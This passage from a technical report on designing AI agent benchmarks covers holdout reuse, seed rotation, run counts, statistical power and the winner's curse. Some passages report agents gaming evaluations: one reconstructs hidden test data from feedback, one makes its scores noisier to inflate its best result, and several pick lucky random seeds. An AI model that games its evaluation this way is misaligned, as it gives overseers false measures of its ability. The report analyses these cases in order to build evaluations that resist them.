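More elaborate methods need less data. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) gives a method whose data requirement grows with the square root of the number of questions, so four times as many questions need about twice as much data. This is close to the best possible for methods that run in a reasonable time and can answer any question about an average.

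### Revealing less with each answer

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues describe a practical version called the reusable holdout in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). It uses one dataset that the analyst can see and one that stays hidden. In a benchmark, these would be a public practice panel and a private one. For each candidate, the evaluator compares the average scores on the two panels. If they are close, it returns the public score, which the agent could have calculated itself. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the private score with random noise added and subtracts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, the evaluator stops answering.

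The agent therefore uses up the budget mainly when it overfits the practice panel. Noise on the scores and threshold stops it from learning much about any one private scenario.

A leaderboard can give even less feedback, because it only has to show the best result so far. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a method that publishes a new score only if it beats the last published score by a set margin. Suppose the margin is 0.01 and the published score is 0.61. Submissions that score 0.614 and 0.605 leave it at 0.61, and one that scores 0.627 raises it to 0.63, the rounded score. The method defeats the majority-vote trick if the margin is large enough, since the agent can no longer tell which guesses did slightly better than chance. Blum and Hardt tested it against attacks and on real submissions to a Kaggle machine-learning competition.

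The Ladder is weaker when one participant holds several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the data required grow in proportion to the number of accounts and with the inverse cube of the permitted error. Ten accounts therefore require about ten times as much data as one, and halving the permitted error requires eight times as much. Ten copies of an AI agent that share their results are in the same position as one person with ten accounts.

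### REUSE and its false promotions

A newer method called REUSE is designed for AI systems that repeatedly modify a program and keep the changes that help. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) defines a promotion as replacing the current version with a changed one, and a false promotion as one where the new version is not really better. REUSE tests every change on the same fixed set of tasks, but the agent learns only which change, if any, was promoted.

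The test counts the tasks on which one version succeeds and the other fails. If the new version were no better, it would win at most half of these on average. REUSE promotes it only if its number of wins would be very unlikely in that case. How unlikely depends on how many different histories could have led to this point. In round t, after p promotions and with K changes to choose from in each round, the permitted error probability for each comparison is

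δ = α / [ t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p) × K^(p+1) ]

Here α is the permitted chance of any false promotion in the whole run, and C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to choose which earlier rounds had promotions. The sum of δ over all possible histories is at most α. Therefore, if the agent receives no information except promotion decisions, the probability that every promotion is a real improvement is at least 1 − α.

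The standard gets strict quickly. With α = 0.05 and K = 8, δ falls from about 0.0016 in the first round to about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ in round 100, after three promotions. If the two versions then differ on 200 tasks, the new one has to win about 156 of them, compared with 113 under an ordinary test at the 5% level.

Sun and colleagues tried REUSE on a program that predicts forest types from map data. A small language model proposed up to eight changes in each of 200 rounds. They repeated the experiment 30 times and used 50,000 separate examples to judge which promotions were false. The table shows the results for an evaluation set of 2,000 examples.

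| Rule for promoting a change | Promotions per run | False promotions, 30 runs | True improvement, points | Overstatement, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score wins | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 | 0.43 |
| A 5% significance test each time | 6.4 | 4 | 6.45 | 0.31 |
| A 5% error budget shared equally by all tests | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 | 0.21 |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 | 0.05 |

When the candidate with the highest score was promoted, 19% of promotions were false. Another common rule had a rate of 20.7%, and REUSE made no false promotions. A larger evaluation set didn't solve the problem by itself, since the highest-score rule still made 71 false promotions with 10,000 examples.

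But the false promotions did little damage to the final program. The highest-score rule ended with a true improvement of 7.04 points, as good as REUSE's, and overstated it by less than half a point. So the benefit of REUSE here was a reliable record of which changes helped, which matters most to someone who wants to learn from the individual changes or has to approve each one.

The experiment also doesn't show that adaptation caused the false promotions. Splitting the error budget equally among the tests corrects for the number of tests but not for adaptation, and it had no false promotions either. With 10,000 examples, its true improvement was 6.90 points, close to the 7.19 for REUSE. Lucky scores over many tests may explain most of the false promotions.

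Sun and colleagues acknowledge that people who reuse benchmarks often overfit less than the worst-case theory allows. Designers can't count on this with AI agents, which sometimes behave like the opponent the theory assumes, one that extracts as much information as it can from every answer. The *EdgeBench* agent that reconstructed the flow data is an example.

### Fixed, fresh or occasionally changed seeds

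Changing the seeds prevents an agent from learning them, but it makes scores harder to compare. Suppose scores vary between scenarios with a standard deviation of 0.2 and the panel has 25 scenarios. If two candidates run on separate draws, the difference between their averages has a standard error of 0.057, so a candidate that is truly 0.02 better would look worse more than a third of the time. Paired comparison runs both candidates on the same 25 scenarios so that much of this variation cancels out.

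Fresh seeds also mean that a candidate that happens to get an easy draw may hold the top score for a long time while better candidates fail to beat it. The evaluator can avoid this by rerunning the current best candidate on each new draw alongside its challenger, which doubles the computation.

*MEGA* (Lee, Lee and Yoo, 2026) describes a compromise between fixed and changing test cases in a system that improves AI agents. The system keeps the same cases for a period called a seed-epoch, so any change in the score within it comes mainly from changes to the agent. When several attempts in a row make almost no difference, the system draws new cases with a new seed. A drop in the score at that point suggests that the earlier gains didn't generalise.

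MEGA also checks a separate validation set at the start, at each change of seed, and whenever the score reaches a new high or recovers from a fall. If the gap between the two sets grows too large, the next epoch can change only the written instructions, not the code, because Lee and colleagues consider changes to instructions less likely to overfit. The whole system averaged 76.6 over four benchmarks, against 69.5 for the best rival. Lee and colleagues didn't test it without seed-epochs, so it isn't clear how much the seed-epochs contributed.

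| Seeds | Risk of fitting them | Comparing candidates | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same throughout | Grows with every submission | Easy | None |
| New for every submission | Very low | Noisy, unless the best candidate runs again each time | Up to double |
| New at intervals | Limited to one interval | Easy within an interval | Rerunning the leading candidates at each change |

For a long search, changing the seeds at intervals is usually best. MEGA changes them when progress stops, which gives the agent time to fit the current seeds first, so a fixed limit on submissions per interval is safer. For a short search with a few dozen submissions, one fixed panel of seeds and an unused final set are enough. None of these choices helps against an agent that exploits the generator.

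### Limits on submissions, feedback and the life of a seed

Blum and Hardt describe limits on score precision and submission rate as "poorly understood heuristics". No formula gives the right limit for an ordinary benchmark, because limits calculated for the worst case are far too strict. The designer has to set limits by judgement and then check whether they work.

1. *Give detailed feedback only on practice scenarios.* Agents need to know where a candidate fails, and *EdgeBench* deliberately provides rich feedback because it measures how well agents learn. A public panel from the same generator can supply scores, logs and error messages for every scenario without revealing anything about the hidden one.

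2. *Return one rounded number from the hidden panel.* Average over all the scenarios, and round to about the size of the noise. If repeated panels would give scores that differ by 0.02, a third decimal place tells an honest agent nothing useful. For a leaderboard, publish only clear improvements.

3. *Limit the number of submissions and the time between them.* *EdgeBench* does both. The limit has to be far below the number of hidden values that an agent could solve for, which 400 submissions with per-case errors was not. Accounts or agents that share information should share one limit.

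4. *Record progress without reporting it.* *EdgeBench* also scores the agent's work at regular intervals on the hidden tests and keeps these results from the agent. Researchers get a full learning curve, and the agent learns nothing from it.

5. *Measure the generalisation gap during the search.* At intervals, run the leading candidates on fresh seeds and keep the scores private. If the gap keeps growing, the agent is fitting the panel and the limits are too loose.

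6. *Retire seeds on a schedule, and immediately after a leak.* Replace them after a fixed number of submissions, or sooner if the gap grows or a candidate contains constants that match particular scenarios. Run a few reference programs on both the old and the new panel so that people can compare scores across the change. The old seeds can then join the practice panel.

7. *Use the final set once.* If someone sees the final score and goes back to improve the candidate, that set has become a search set, and the next result needs new seeds. To show that nobody chose the final seeds to suit a candidate, the organiser can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of them before the search and the seeds themselves afterwards.

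## How many seeds and scenarios to run

A final set can be used only once, so the designer has to choose its size before seeing any scores from it. The right size depends on how much scores vary and on the smallest improvement the benchmark should detect.

### Two kinds of spread

Scores vary between scenarios because some are harder than others. They also vary between seeds on the same scenario. Let sb be the standard deviation between scenarios (comparing the candidate's true average on each one), and let sw be the standard deviation between seeds within a scenario. If the evaluator draws m scenarios at random and runs k new seeds on each, the variance of the candidate's mean score is

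sb²/m + sw²/(mk)

The square root of this is the standard error, which is roughly how far the measured score typically lies from the expected score.

Extra seeds shrink only the second term, while extra scenarios shrink both. Suppose sb is 10, sw is 20, and the budget is 100 runs.

| Scenarios | Seeds on each | Variance from scenarios | Variance from seeds | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
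| 100 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 4 | 3.7 |
| 5 | 20 | 20 | 4 | 4.9 |

A new scenario for every run is the best use of the budget, even though seeds cause most of the variation here. With only ten scenarios, the standard error would never fall below 3.2, however many seeds the evaluator ran. *Sample size estimation for power and accuracy in the experimental comparison* (2018) credits Birattari with the general result that the best way to estimate average performance over a class of problems is to use as many problems as possible and run each one once.

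This loss of precision is easy to miss, because anyone who treats the 100 runs as independent will divide their standard deviation of about 22 by √100 and report a standard error of about 2.2 for all three designs. For five scenarios, that is less than half the true figure. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured the effect of the same mistake on DROP, a reading test that asks many questions about each passage. Treating the questions as independent gave a standard error of 0.44 points, when the correct figure was 1.34. Treating scenarios from the same template as independent, such as ten variations on one map, also understates the standard error.

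### Running a pilot

The designer can estimate both spreads with a small pilot. For example, run a typical candidate on 20 scenarios with five seeds each.

1. Calculate the variance of the five scores on each scenario, and average these 20 variances. This estimates sw². Suppose it is 400.
2. Calculate the variance of the 20 scenario averages. Suppose it is 180. Some of this is leftover seed noise, which contributes sw²/5, or 80.
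3. Subtract the leftover noise. This leaves 100 as the estimate of sb², so sb is about 10.

It helps to run the pilot on several kinds of candidate, since a cautious controller's scores may vary much less than a fast one's. The final set should not include the pilot's seeds.

A small pilot tends to underestimate the noise. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) give an example in *How Many Random Seeds?* of an experiment that needs 17 seeds per algorithm. An unlucky pilot of five runs could put the standard deviation 40% too low, which would lead the experimenter to choose only seven seeds. They recommend at least 20 pilot runs, and then using more seeds than the calculation gives. The accuracy of the sb estimate depends mostly on the number of scenarios, so five scenarios with 20 seeds each would make a poor pilot.

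Even 20 scenarios can miss a rare disaster, just as random inputs can miss a rare fault in a kernel. Suppose a robot controller scores 300 on 99% of terrains and −100 on the rest. The true standard deviation is about 40, but in 82% of pilot runs with 20 random terrains, every score would be 300 and the measured standard deviation would be zero.

A good pilot can also save a lot of runs. The worst-case guarantee for a final set required 740 scenarios to measure one candidate to within 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the pilot scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, about 60 scenarios give roughly the same precision.

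### When to repeat seeds on a scenario

Running each scenario once is best for estimating an average, but some benchmarks serve other purposes. A hospital that wants to know how well a delivery robot will work in its own corridors needs many runs on that one map.

Repeated runs also show whether a candidate succeeds reliably. *ORAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of planning and scheduling problems, ran one agent three times on every task. The agent solved 11 of the 34 hard tasks at least once but only one in all three runs. One run per task would have given a fair estimate of the success rate but would not have shown this inconsistency.

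New scenarios may also be expensive. If preparing a scenario costs as much as c runs, the most efficient number of seeds per scenario is

k = (sw/sb) × √c

With sw = 20, sb = 10 and c = 9, this gives six seeds. Each further repeat helps less. Miller gives the example of a pass-or-fail test where the chance of passing each question is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Compared with one run per question, two runs cut the variance of the score by a third and four cut it by half, but more runs can never cut it by more than two thirds.

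Some agents are so consistent that repeats add almost no information. *cua-speedrun* (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra five times on each of 50 computer-use tasks. With the standard setup, the agent's partial-credit score was the same in all five runs on 48 of the tasks. To get a more precise average for that agent, it would be better to add tasks than repeats.

Using one fixed seed for each scenario makes repeated runs agree, but the score still depends partly on luck. In the formula, the seed variation becomes part of the variation between scenarios, which repeats can't reduce. Miller advises against lowering a language model's "temperature" (the randomness of its answers) for a similar reason. In one of Miller's examples, removing the randomness triples the smallest variance achievable by repeating runs.

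### A fixed list of scenarios

The formula changes if the scenarios in the test are the only ones that matter. Suppose a company has ten warehouses and wants the best scheduler for those ten. It has not sampled them from anything, so the first term disappears and the variance is

sw²/(mk)

With ten seeds per warehouse, the standard error is 2.0 instead of 3.7. Extra seeds are now the only way to reduce it.

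*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports an experiment in which a small coding agent attempted 128 tasks four times each in each of two sessions. The agent succeeded in 103 of 512 runs in the first session and 97 in the second. Most tasks gave the same result every time (the agent never solved 83 and always solved ten), so the run-to-run standard deviation of the total score was only 1.01 percentage points, against 1.75 from the usual formula for 512 independent runs.

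But the 1.01-point error measures only how much the score would vary if the same 128 tasks were run again. If those tasks were a random sample of coding tasks, the two-term formula would give a standard error of about 3 points for coding tasks in general. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes this distinction when it limits the conclusion of one small experiment to "these five fixed tasks and no wider population". People quote most benchmark scores as measures of a general ability, so those scores usually need the larger error.

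### How many runs to detect an improvement

People usually want to know whether one candidate is better than another. To plan the comparison, the designer first picks d, the smallest improvement worth detecting. *Sample size estimation for power and accuracy in the experimental comparison* criticises researchers who compare algorithms for rarely taking this step.

*Statistical power* is the probability that a test detects a real improvement of size d. By convention, experimenters accept a 5% chance of announcing a difference when there is none, and aim for 80% power. The number of runs then follows in three steps:

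1. If the candidates are equally good, the measured difference is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero only 5% of the time. The test therefore announces a difference beyond that point.
2. If the true difference is d, the measured difference is above d minus 0.84 standard errors 80% of the time.
3. The test therefore has 80% power when d equals 1.96 + 0.84 standard errors.

In a paired comparison, both candidates run on the same n combinations of scenario and seed, and the evaluator analyses the n differences. The squared standard error is the variance of these differences divided by n, so

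n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance of the differences / d²

Halving d means four times as many runs.

Pairing helps more when the two candidates' scores are more strongly correlated. If each candidate's scores have variance v and the correlation between them is r, the variance of the differences is 2v(1 − r). In the earlier example, v is 10² + 20², or 500. The table shows how many runs are needed to detect an improvement of 3 points when each run uses a new scenario.

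| Correlation | Variance of the differences | Runs per candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no pairing) | 1,000 | about 870 |
| 0.2 | 800 | about 700 |
| 0.5 | 500 | about 435 |
| 0.8 | 200 | about 175 |
| 0.95 | 50 | about 45 |

With a correlation of 0.8, pairing cuts the number of runs needed by four fifths. If the designer can do only 100 runs per candidate, the paired test detects the improvement 56% of the time, compared with 16% for the unpaired test.

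Differences between scenarios account for only 100 of the 500 units of variance, so sharing scenarios alone gives a correlation of at most 0.2, even if both candidates find exactly the same scenarios hard. To reach 0.8, a seed that is lucky for one candidate must also tend to be lucky for the other.

Pairing also can't remove real differences in what the candidates are good at. For example, one scheduler may be 10 points ahead of another on steady loads and 4 points behind on bursts. The two-term variance formula also applies to the paired score differences, with sb measuring how much the true lead varies between scenarios. If the lead varies a lot, the comparison needs more scenarios rather than more seeds.

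Miller recommends paired comparison for language-model tests and concludes that new tests should have at least 1,000 questions. In the supporting example, 969 questions are needed to detect a 3-point difference between two models whose scores have a correlation of 0.5. The arithmetic seems to contain a slip, since those assumptions give a variance of 1/12 for the differences, not 1/9, which lowers the requirement to about 730 questions. Many benchmarks still have far fewer than that.

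### When shared seeds don't match

Giving two candidates the same seed doesn't guarantee that they face the same random events. The seed determines a fixed sequence of numbers, and the simulator takes the next one whenever it needs a random number. If one candidate causes the simulator to take an extra number, every later event in its run gets a different number.

Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026), in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, illustrate this with a simulated epidemic:

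- Without a vaccine, the first number infects person 1. The second sets that person's incubation time, and the third decides whether person 2 catches the disease.
- With a vaccine, the same first number leaves person 1 healthy. There is no incubation time to draw, so the second number decides whether person 2 catches the disease.

Vaccinating person 1 can therefore change what happens to person 2, although nothing in the model connects them. The same thing can happen in a scheduling benchmark. Suppose the simulator draws a repair time whenever a busy machine breaks down. If one scheduler keeps the machine busy and another leaves it idle, the simulator skips the draw for the second, and the two schedulers face different jobs for the rest of the day.

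Each candidate's average over many seeds is still correct, but the pairing becomes less effective. Buffalo and colleagues warn that sharing seeds in this way can even increase the variance of the difference between candidates.

If events such as job arrivals don't depend on what the candidate does, the simplest fix is to generate them all before the candidate starts. The candidate's own random choices should use a separate generator. For events that do depend on the candidate, Buffalo and colleagues recommend calculating each random number from the seed and a label for the event, such as "machine 4, third breakdown, repair time". Skipping one event then leaves the random numbers for the others unchanged. The older method of giving each type of event its own generator helps less, because skipping an event can still change the numbers for later events of the same type. *Noise-free comparison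 of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (2024) describes a single central generator as typical of epidemic simulations, so a designer who adapts an existing simulator should check whether it uses one.

Using labels means deciding which events count as the same. "Machine 4's third breakdown" and "machine 4's breakdown on Tuesday" may be the same event for one scheduler and different events for another. Some events will happen under only one candidate and have no counterpart.

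Buffalo and colleagues also suggest a placebo test. Add a step that draws one random number and does nothing with it. If any score changes, the random events are out of step. (If no score changes, they may still get out of step in other ways.)

Some candidates share no random events. Two packing programs may each restart their search from random positions, and a lucky restart for one doesn't make a lucky restart for the other more likely. Parallel hardware can also produce different results from the same seed. The pilot should therefore measure the correlation, and the designer should plan for 870 runs instead of 175 if it is near zero.

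### What the few-seed studies established, 2017–2021

Most of the early evidence comes from deep reinforcement learning. In these studies, a "seed" usually means a whole training run, which takes a lot of computing time, so researchers often used five or fewer.

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained the same algorithm ten times to make a simulated two-legged cheetah run, changing only the seed. They split the ten runs into two groups of five and compared the averages as if they came from different algorithms. The groups looked clearly different, with a p-value of 0.0016. Results from five seeds can therefore mislead, though we can't tell from one split how often this happens.

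Colas and colleagues measured how often statistical tests find a difference between two groups of runs when there is none. They took 42 runs of one algorithm on the same cheetah task, repeatedly drew two groups at random, and tested for a difference. With five runs per group, the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, gave false alarms about 10% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Welch's t-test, which makes more allowance for small samples, gave them only slightly more than 5% of the time. Colas and colleagues recommend Welch's t-test and advise against using the bootstrap with fewer than 20 runs.

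Running too few seeds can also hide a real improvement. In another comparison by Colas and colleagues, two versions of an algorithm averaged 3,523 and 4,905 over five seeds each, but a t-test showed no significant difference. If the true gap was as large as the measured one, the test had a 51% chance of missing it. With ten seeds, the calculated chance fell to 19%, and a new experiment of that size did show a significant difference.

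Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, showed that published rankings were unreliable because they were based on too few runs. They ran five well-known algorithms 100 times each on a set of 26 Atari games, where most papers had used three to ten runs. Published medians were often far too high or too low, and one algorithm that had seemed worse than another may be better. They estimated that reliable medians took 50 to 100 runs, more than the 20 or 30 commonly thought to be enough. Detecting an algorithm that was truly 10% better by comparing medians took about 100 runs.

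Since that was impractical for most researchers, Agarwal and colleagues recommended reporting a range instead of a single number, and using the interquartile mean, which needs fewer runs than the median. They calculated their ranges by resampling the runs within each game, so the ranges don't account for how the algorithms might do on games outside the fixed list of 26.

### The same problem in 2026

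Recent advice on the number of runs varies widely because the amount of noise varies. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) recommends about nine runs per coding agent to detect a 2-point improvement and 36 to detect a 1-point improvement. *What Broke & Why* (2026), on training language models by reinforcement learning, puts the number for a 2-point improvement at about 99. Both use the same power formula, in which the required number of runs grows with the square of the standard deviation between runs. That standard deviation was typically 1.5 points in the first case and about 5 in the second. Copying a number of runs from another benchmark is therefore a bad idea. A run of a coding agent here means an attempt at every task in the benchmark, so nine runs can involve thousands of attempts.

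Comparing AI agents rather than just the programs they submit adds another source of noise, because an agent may find a good program in one search and a poor one in the next. With R independent searches, the variance of the agent's average score has an extra term, sr²/R, where sr is the standard deviation between searches. Testing each final program on more scenarios can't reduce this term.

Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, found the same kind of noise between training runs, and it reversed their verdict on a method. They had a language model improve at mathematics by training on its own solutions. One method, STaR, kept the solutions with the correct answer. The other kept the solutions that agreed with the model's most common answer, without using the correct answers. They divided the number of problems the model lost the ability to solve by the number it gained, so a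 figure above 1 means it lost more than it gained.

| Training seed | STaR: lost per gained | Majority vote: lost per gained | Majority vote: change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.70 | 0.55 | +4.0 points |
| Second | 0.74 | 1.53 | −2.8 points |
| Third | 0.45 | 1.33 | −1.0 points |

On the first seed, majority voting looked useful and less destructive than STaR, but on the other two it did more harm than good. Xu and colleagues had already sampled 128 answers to every problem, so testing the first trained model more carefully would only have confirmed the wrong impression.

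They recommend at least three training seeds, which is enough to expose this kind of instability but not to measure it. Pooling the two later seeds would have given a p-value of 0.0076 for the difference between the methods, but they refused to rely on it because the seeds disagreed so much. Three seeds are more convincing when the effect is large. On a second test, learning from a stronger model raised accuracy by 13 to 16 points on every seed, while majority voting changed it by +3.3, −1.5 and +0.7 points.

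Using the same few seeds on every task causes a related problem, because an unlucky seed may lower the scores on all of them. The analysis must then allow for uncertainty in both the seeds and the tasks. *Evaluating Agents Across Runtime Contracts* (2026) does this by resampling both. With three seeds and eight tasks, the resulting range excluded zero, but the paper does not rely on it.

Some automated research systems now check their gains against measured noise. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (Jain and Linares, 2026) describes an AI agent that develops control policies for spacecraft. The system trains a baseline with several seeds to measure the standard deviation between runs, and accepts a new policy only if its average over new seeds beats the baseline by at least two of those standard deviations. This rule is strict, because it rejects any smaller gain even if hundreds of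 seeds confirm it. It also depends on a good estimate of the noise, but the method allows as few as two baseline seeds. For one of their measures, Xu and colleagues found that four repeat evaluations of an untrained model gave an unreliable estimate of the noise, while nine gave a fairly stable one.

### A gain on 24 tasks and on 500

*Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (Lumer, Sen and colleagues, 2026) shows how the size of a panel affects the reported gain. The researchers used an automatic optimiser to rewrite the instructions of an agent that writes research reports with citations. Language models scored the reports from 0 to 1. The optimiser chose its best prompt using 24 validation tasks, and the researchers then tested that prompt on 500 tasks about other topics.

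The best prompt improved the score by 0.202 on the 24 tasks but by only 0.079 on the 500. Lumer and colleagues attribute the gap to the small panel and the noisy judges. Memorisation seems a less likely cause, because nearly half of the prompt was a list of answers to training questions, yet it gained only 0.090 on those questions.

The power formula supports this. On the 500 tasks, the paired differences had a standard deviation of about 0.32. If the validation tasks were equally noisy, the standard error on 24 of them was 0.065, and the panel could reliably detect only gains of about 0.18 or more. With that much noise and seven prompts to choose from, much of the winner's lead could easily have been luck. Detecting a true gain of 0.079 with 80% power takes about 130 tasks. With 500 tasks, the standard error was 0.014, and the 95% range for the gain was 0.051 to 0.107.

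The 500 tasks cover 254 topics, and scores on questions about the same topic may be correlated. Even if each topic counted only once, the standard error would be about 0.02 and the gain would still be clear. Two more runs of the optimiser gave test gains of 0.130 and 0.112. Across the three runs, the validation gain exceeded the test gain by between 0.034 and 0.160, so the gap from one run would be a poor guide to how much to discount the next validation score.

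### Noise and omission

More draws make a score more precise, but they can't correct for scenarios that the generator never produces. Suppose a scheduler averages 80 under normal loads and 20 in a surge, and surges make up 10% of real use. Its true expected score is 74. If the benchmark leaves out surges, then with the spreads used above, 100 scenarios give a score of about 80 with a standard error of 2.2. Running 10,000 scenarios cuts the standard error to 0.22, but the score is still about 80. The larger test is more misleading because it would make readers more confident in the wrong score.

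The formulas in this section can't reveal such a gap, because the pilot and the final set draw from the same generator. Adding 20 surges to the panel and weighting them as 10% of the score would improve the score's accuracy more than thousands of extra runs under normal loads would.

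## Picking a winner without rewarding luck

Even when a panel covers the right scenarios, every score contains some error. The highest of many scores therefore tends to be too high (the winner's curse), and this bias grows as an agent submits more candidates.

### How much luck adds to the top score

Suppose K candidates are equally good, and each measured score has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation e. On average, the highest score exceeds the candidates' true quality by e times a factor that depends only on K.

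| Candidates (K) | Factor | False gain if e = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 4.1 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 7.1 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 10.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 13.0 |

With 16 candidates, the winner looks about 7 points better than it is. Four times as many independent runs per candidate would halve both the standard error, e, and this false gain.

The factor grows slowly as the search gets longer. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that the average overstatement is at most e√(2 ln K), or 3.7e for 1,000 candidates, even if the candidates' errors are correlated. The proof assumes that large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution. A game in which one run in a hundred scores ten times the average would violate that assumption.

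Real candidates also differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is genuine. If their true scores have a standard deviation s, the genuine share of the winner's lead over the average candidate is

s² / (s² + e²)

With s = 3 and e = 4, the highest of 16 scores is about 8.8 points above the average, of which 3.2 are real and 5.6 are luck. The top scorer is still the best choice here because all the scores are equally noisy.

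Averaging more runs reduces only the errors that differ between them. Afrin and Shihab studied panels of language models that judge answers. With ten judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging cuts the error by 26%, compared with 68% if the errors were independent. Close agreement among the judges does not prove they are accurate, because they may share the same mistake.

### Agents that make their scores noisier

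An agent can deliberately make its scores more variable, as the *EdgeBench* agent did when it removed the fixed seed from its NetHack program. Its best score over 311 submissions was about three times its mean. The designers caught this while developing the task, so these are not official results. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) classifies the case as a loophole in the evaluation pipeline, which seems right because the agent exploited the rule for which scores are kept rather than the game itself.

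NetHack scores vary widely even without such tricks. According to *Insights From the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (2022), the winning program had a median score of 5,300 but scored above 30,000 in 1 in 20 of its games as a Valkyrie, one of the easier roles. Anyone who ran it for 20 Valkyrie games and reported only the best would have a 64% chance of reporting a score above 30,000.

Larger panels alone are a hard way to fix this, as an invented example shows. A steady program averages 500 with a standard deviation of 50, and an erratic one averages 450 with a standard deviation of 300. An agent submits each 311 times and keeps the best score. With one run per submission, the steady program's best is about 645 and the erratic one's about 1,320. If each submission's score is an average of 25 runs, the erratic program still wins by about 620 to 530. The steady program wins only with panels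 of about 210 runs or more. Re-scoring both on fresh seeds removes the erratic program's advantage, because its expected score is 450 however often the agent has submitted it.

The best score so far can never fall, and it may rise even if the agent learns nothing. *EdgeBench* checked for this on 17 tasks by comparing one continuous 12-hour run of Claude Opus 4.8 with the best of six separate two-hour runs. The continuous run scored 43.0 and the best of the separate runs scored 36.1, so the agent did benefit from experience. Both figures are still best scores, so either may include lucky evaluations.

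*Accelerate Bench* (2026), a benchmark of program optimisation, reports the median of three runs on each task. An agent's reward on the same task varies by 6.9 to 13.2 points between runs. If those figures are standard deviations, reporting the best of three instead would add roughly 6 to 11 points.

### Picking a lucky training seed

When the task involves training a model, an agent can raise its score by picking a lucky training seed. Many automated research systems resemble Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch, in which an agent repeatedly edits a script that trains a small language model. Askarbekuly et al. (2026) explain in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* that the agent can change the training file but not the evaluation file, and keeps only changes that improve the score. These rules don't stop the agent from changing the random seed. In the project's progress plot, the last improvement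 the agent kept was changing the seed from 42 to 137.

Telling an agent the true goal may not stop it from searching over random seeds. A reader's comment on *automated alignment runs are hard to study*, a LessWrong post, describes an image task in which Claude's instructions named a hidden test set as the true goal and warned against overfitting the other sets. Claude's last 13 submissions were still variations of one algorithm with different random seeds. This is only one anecdote, and the requirement to make 20 submissions may have encouraged Claude to fill its quota this way.

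A new seed can be a real improvement if the candidate is a finished model, because some seeds produce better models than others. It is legitimate to choose one that also does well on fresh data. But if the candidate is a training method, the gain will probably vanish when someone trains with another seed.

Jain and Linares designed their spacecraft system to avoid rewarding lucky seeds. It ignores the seed when listing candidates, so one set of settings tried with 13 seeds counts as one candidate. It then retrains the top few with new seeds and reports the average of the new runs instead of the original winning score.

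The system discards any new run whose best training loss is more than double the original's, to exclude runs disrupted by a busy machine. This could also exclude a run that did badly because of its seed, which would let luck back in by making the average too favourable. It would be safer to discard runs only on evidence of a machine fault, whatever their results.

The system also undoes the agent's changes one at a time to check which ones mattered. In one project, five of nine changes were clearly needed and four seemed to do nothing. But undoing all four together made the policy worse, so the system kept them. A change that seems to do nothing on its own may therefore still contribute in combination with others.

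### A study of luck over a whole search

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured how luck builds up when a search keeps whatever scores better. Their candidates were written instructions for a language model, not optimisation programs, but the loop is similar:

1. The model reads its current instruction and four examples that it got wrong, then writes four new versions.
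2. The evaluator scores each version on a fixed set of 16, 64 or 256 questions.
3. The best new version replaces the current one if it scores higher. This rule is called greedy acceptance.
4. The loop repeats for 20 rounds.

Hu and Tang call the fixed set a "selection set", but in this report's terms it is a search set, because its scores guide every round. They measured true accuracy on 600 held-out questions not used in the search. The tasks were sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77), and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K).

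They wrote down their hypotheses before starting the main study. The study used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters and ran eight searches for each combination of settings. The table shows the results of greedy acceptance, in percentage points.

| Task and model size | True gain, 16 questions | True gain, 256 questions | Final score minus true accuracy, 16 questions | Final score minus true accuracy, 256 questions |
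|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, 1.5 billion | 13.7 | 24.2 | 17.3 | 1.4 |
| TREC, 7 billion | 14.0 | 20.4 | 16.6 | 1.3 |
| Banking77, 1.5 billion | −0.6 | −0.5 | 13.2 | 2.7 |
| GSM8K, 1.5 billion | 1.5 | 3.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 |

The final score exceeded true accuracy by 13 to 20 points in searches with 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points in searches with 256. The reduction was statistically significant in three of the four settings and narrowly missed significance on Banking77, where the searches with 16 questions showed an average gain of 12.5 points while true accuracy fell slightly. The larger set also produced better instructions on TREC, but not clearly on the other tasks.

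Luck had so much influence partly because most proposed changes were harmful. In separate runs where Hu and Tang scored every candidate on the held-out questions, only 4% to 39% of rewrites after the first round were real improvements. Suppose a change truly lowers the score by 4 points, and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 4 points. The change will look like an improvement about 16% of the time. When it does, its measured gain will average 2.1 points, which is 6.1 points above its true effect.

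Hu and Tang's model of this process accounts for the errors that candidates share and for how acceptance filters them. With 16 questions, the gains from changes accepted in the first round were overstated by 9.1 points on average, and the model predicted 9.0. With 64 questions, the average overstatement was 3.2 points, against a predicted 3.8. The model was less accurate in some individual settings, such as Banking77, where the overstatement was 12.9 points against a predicted 7.0.

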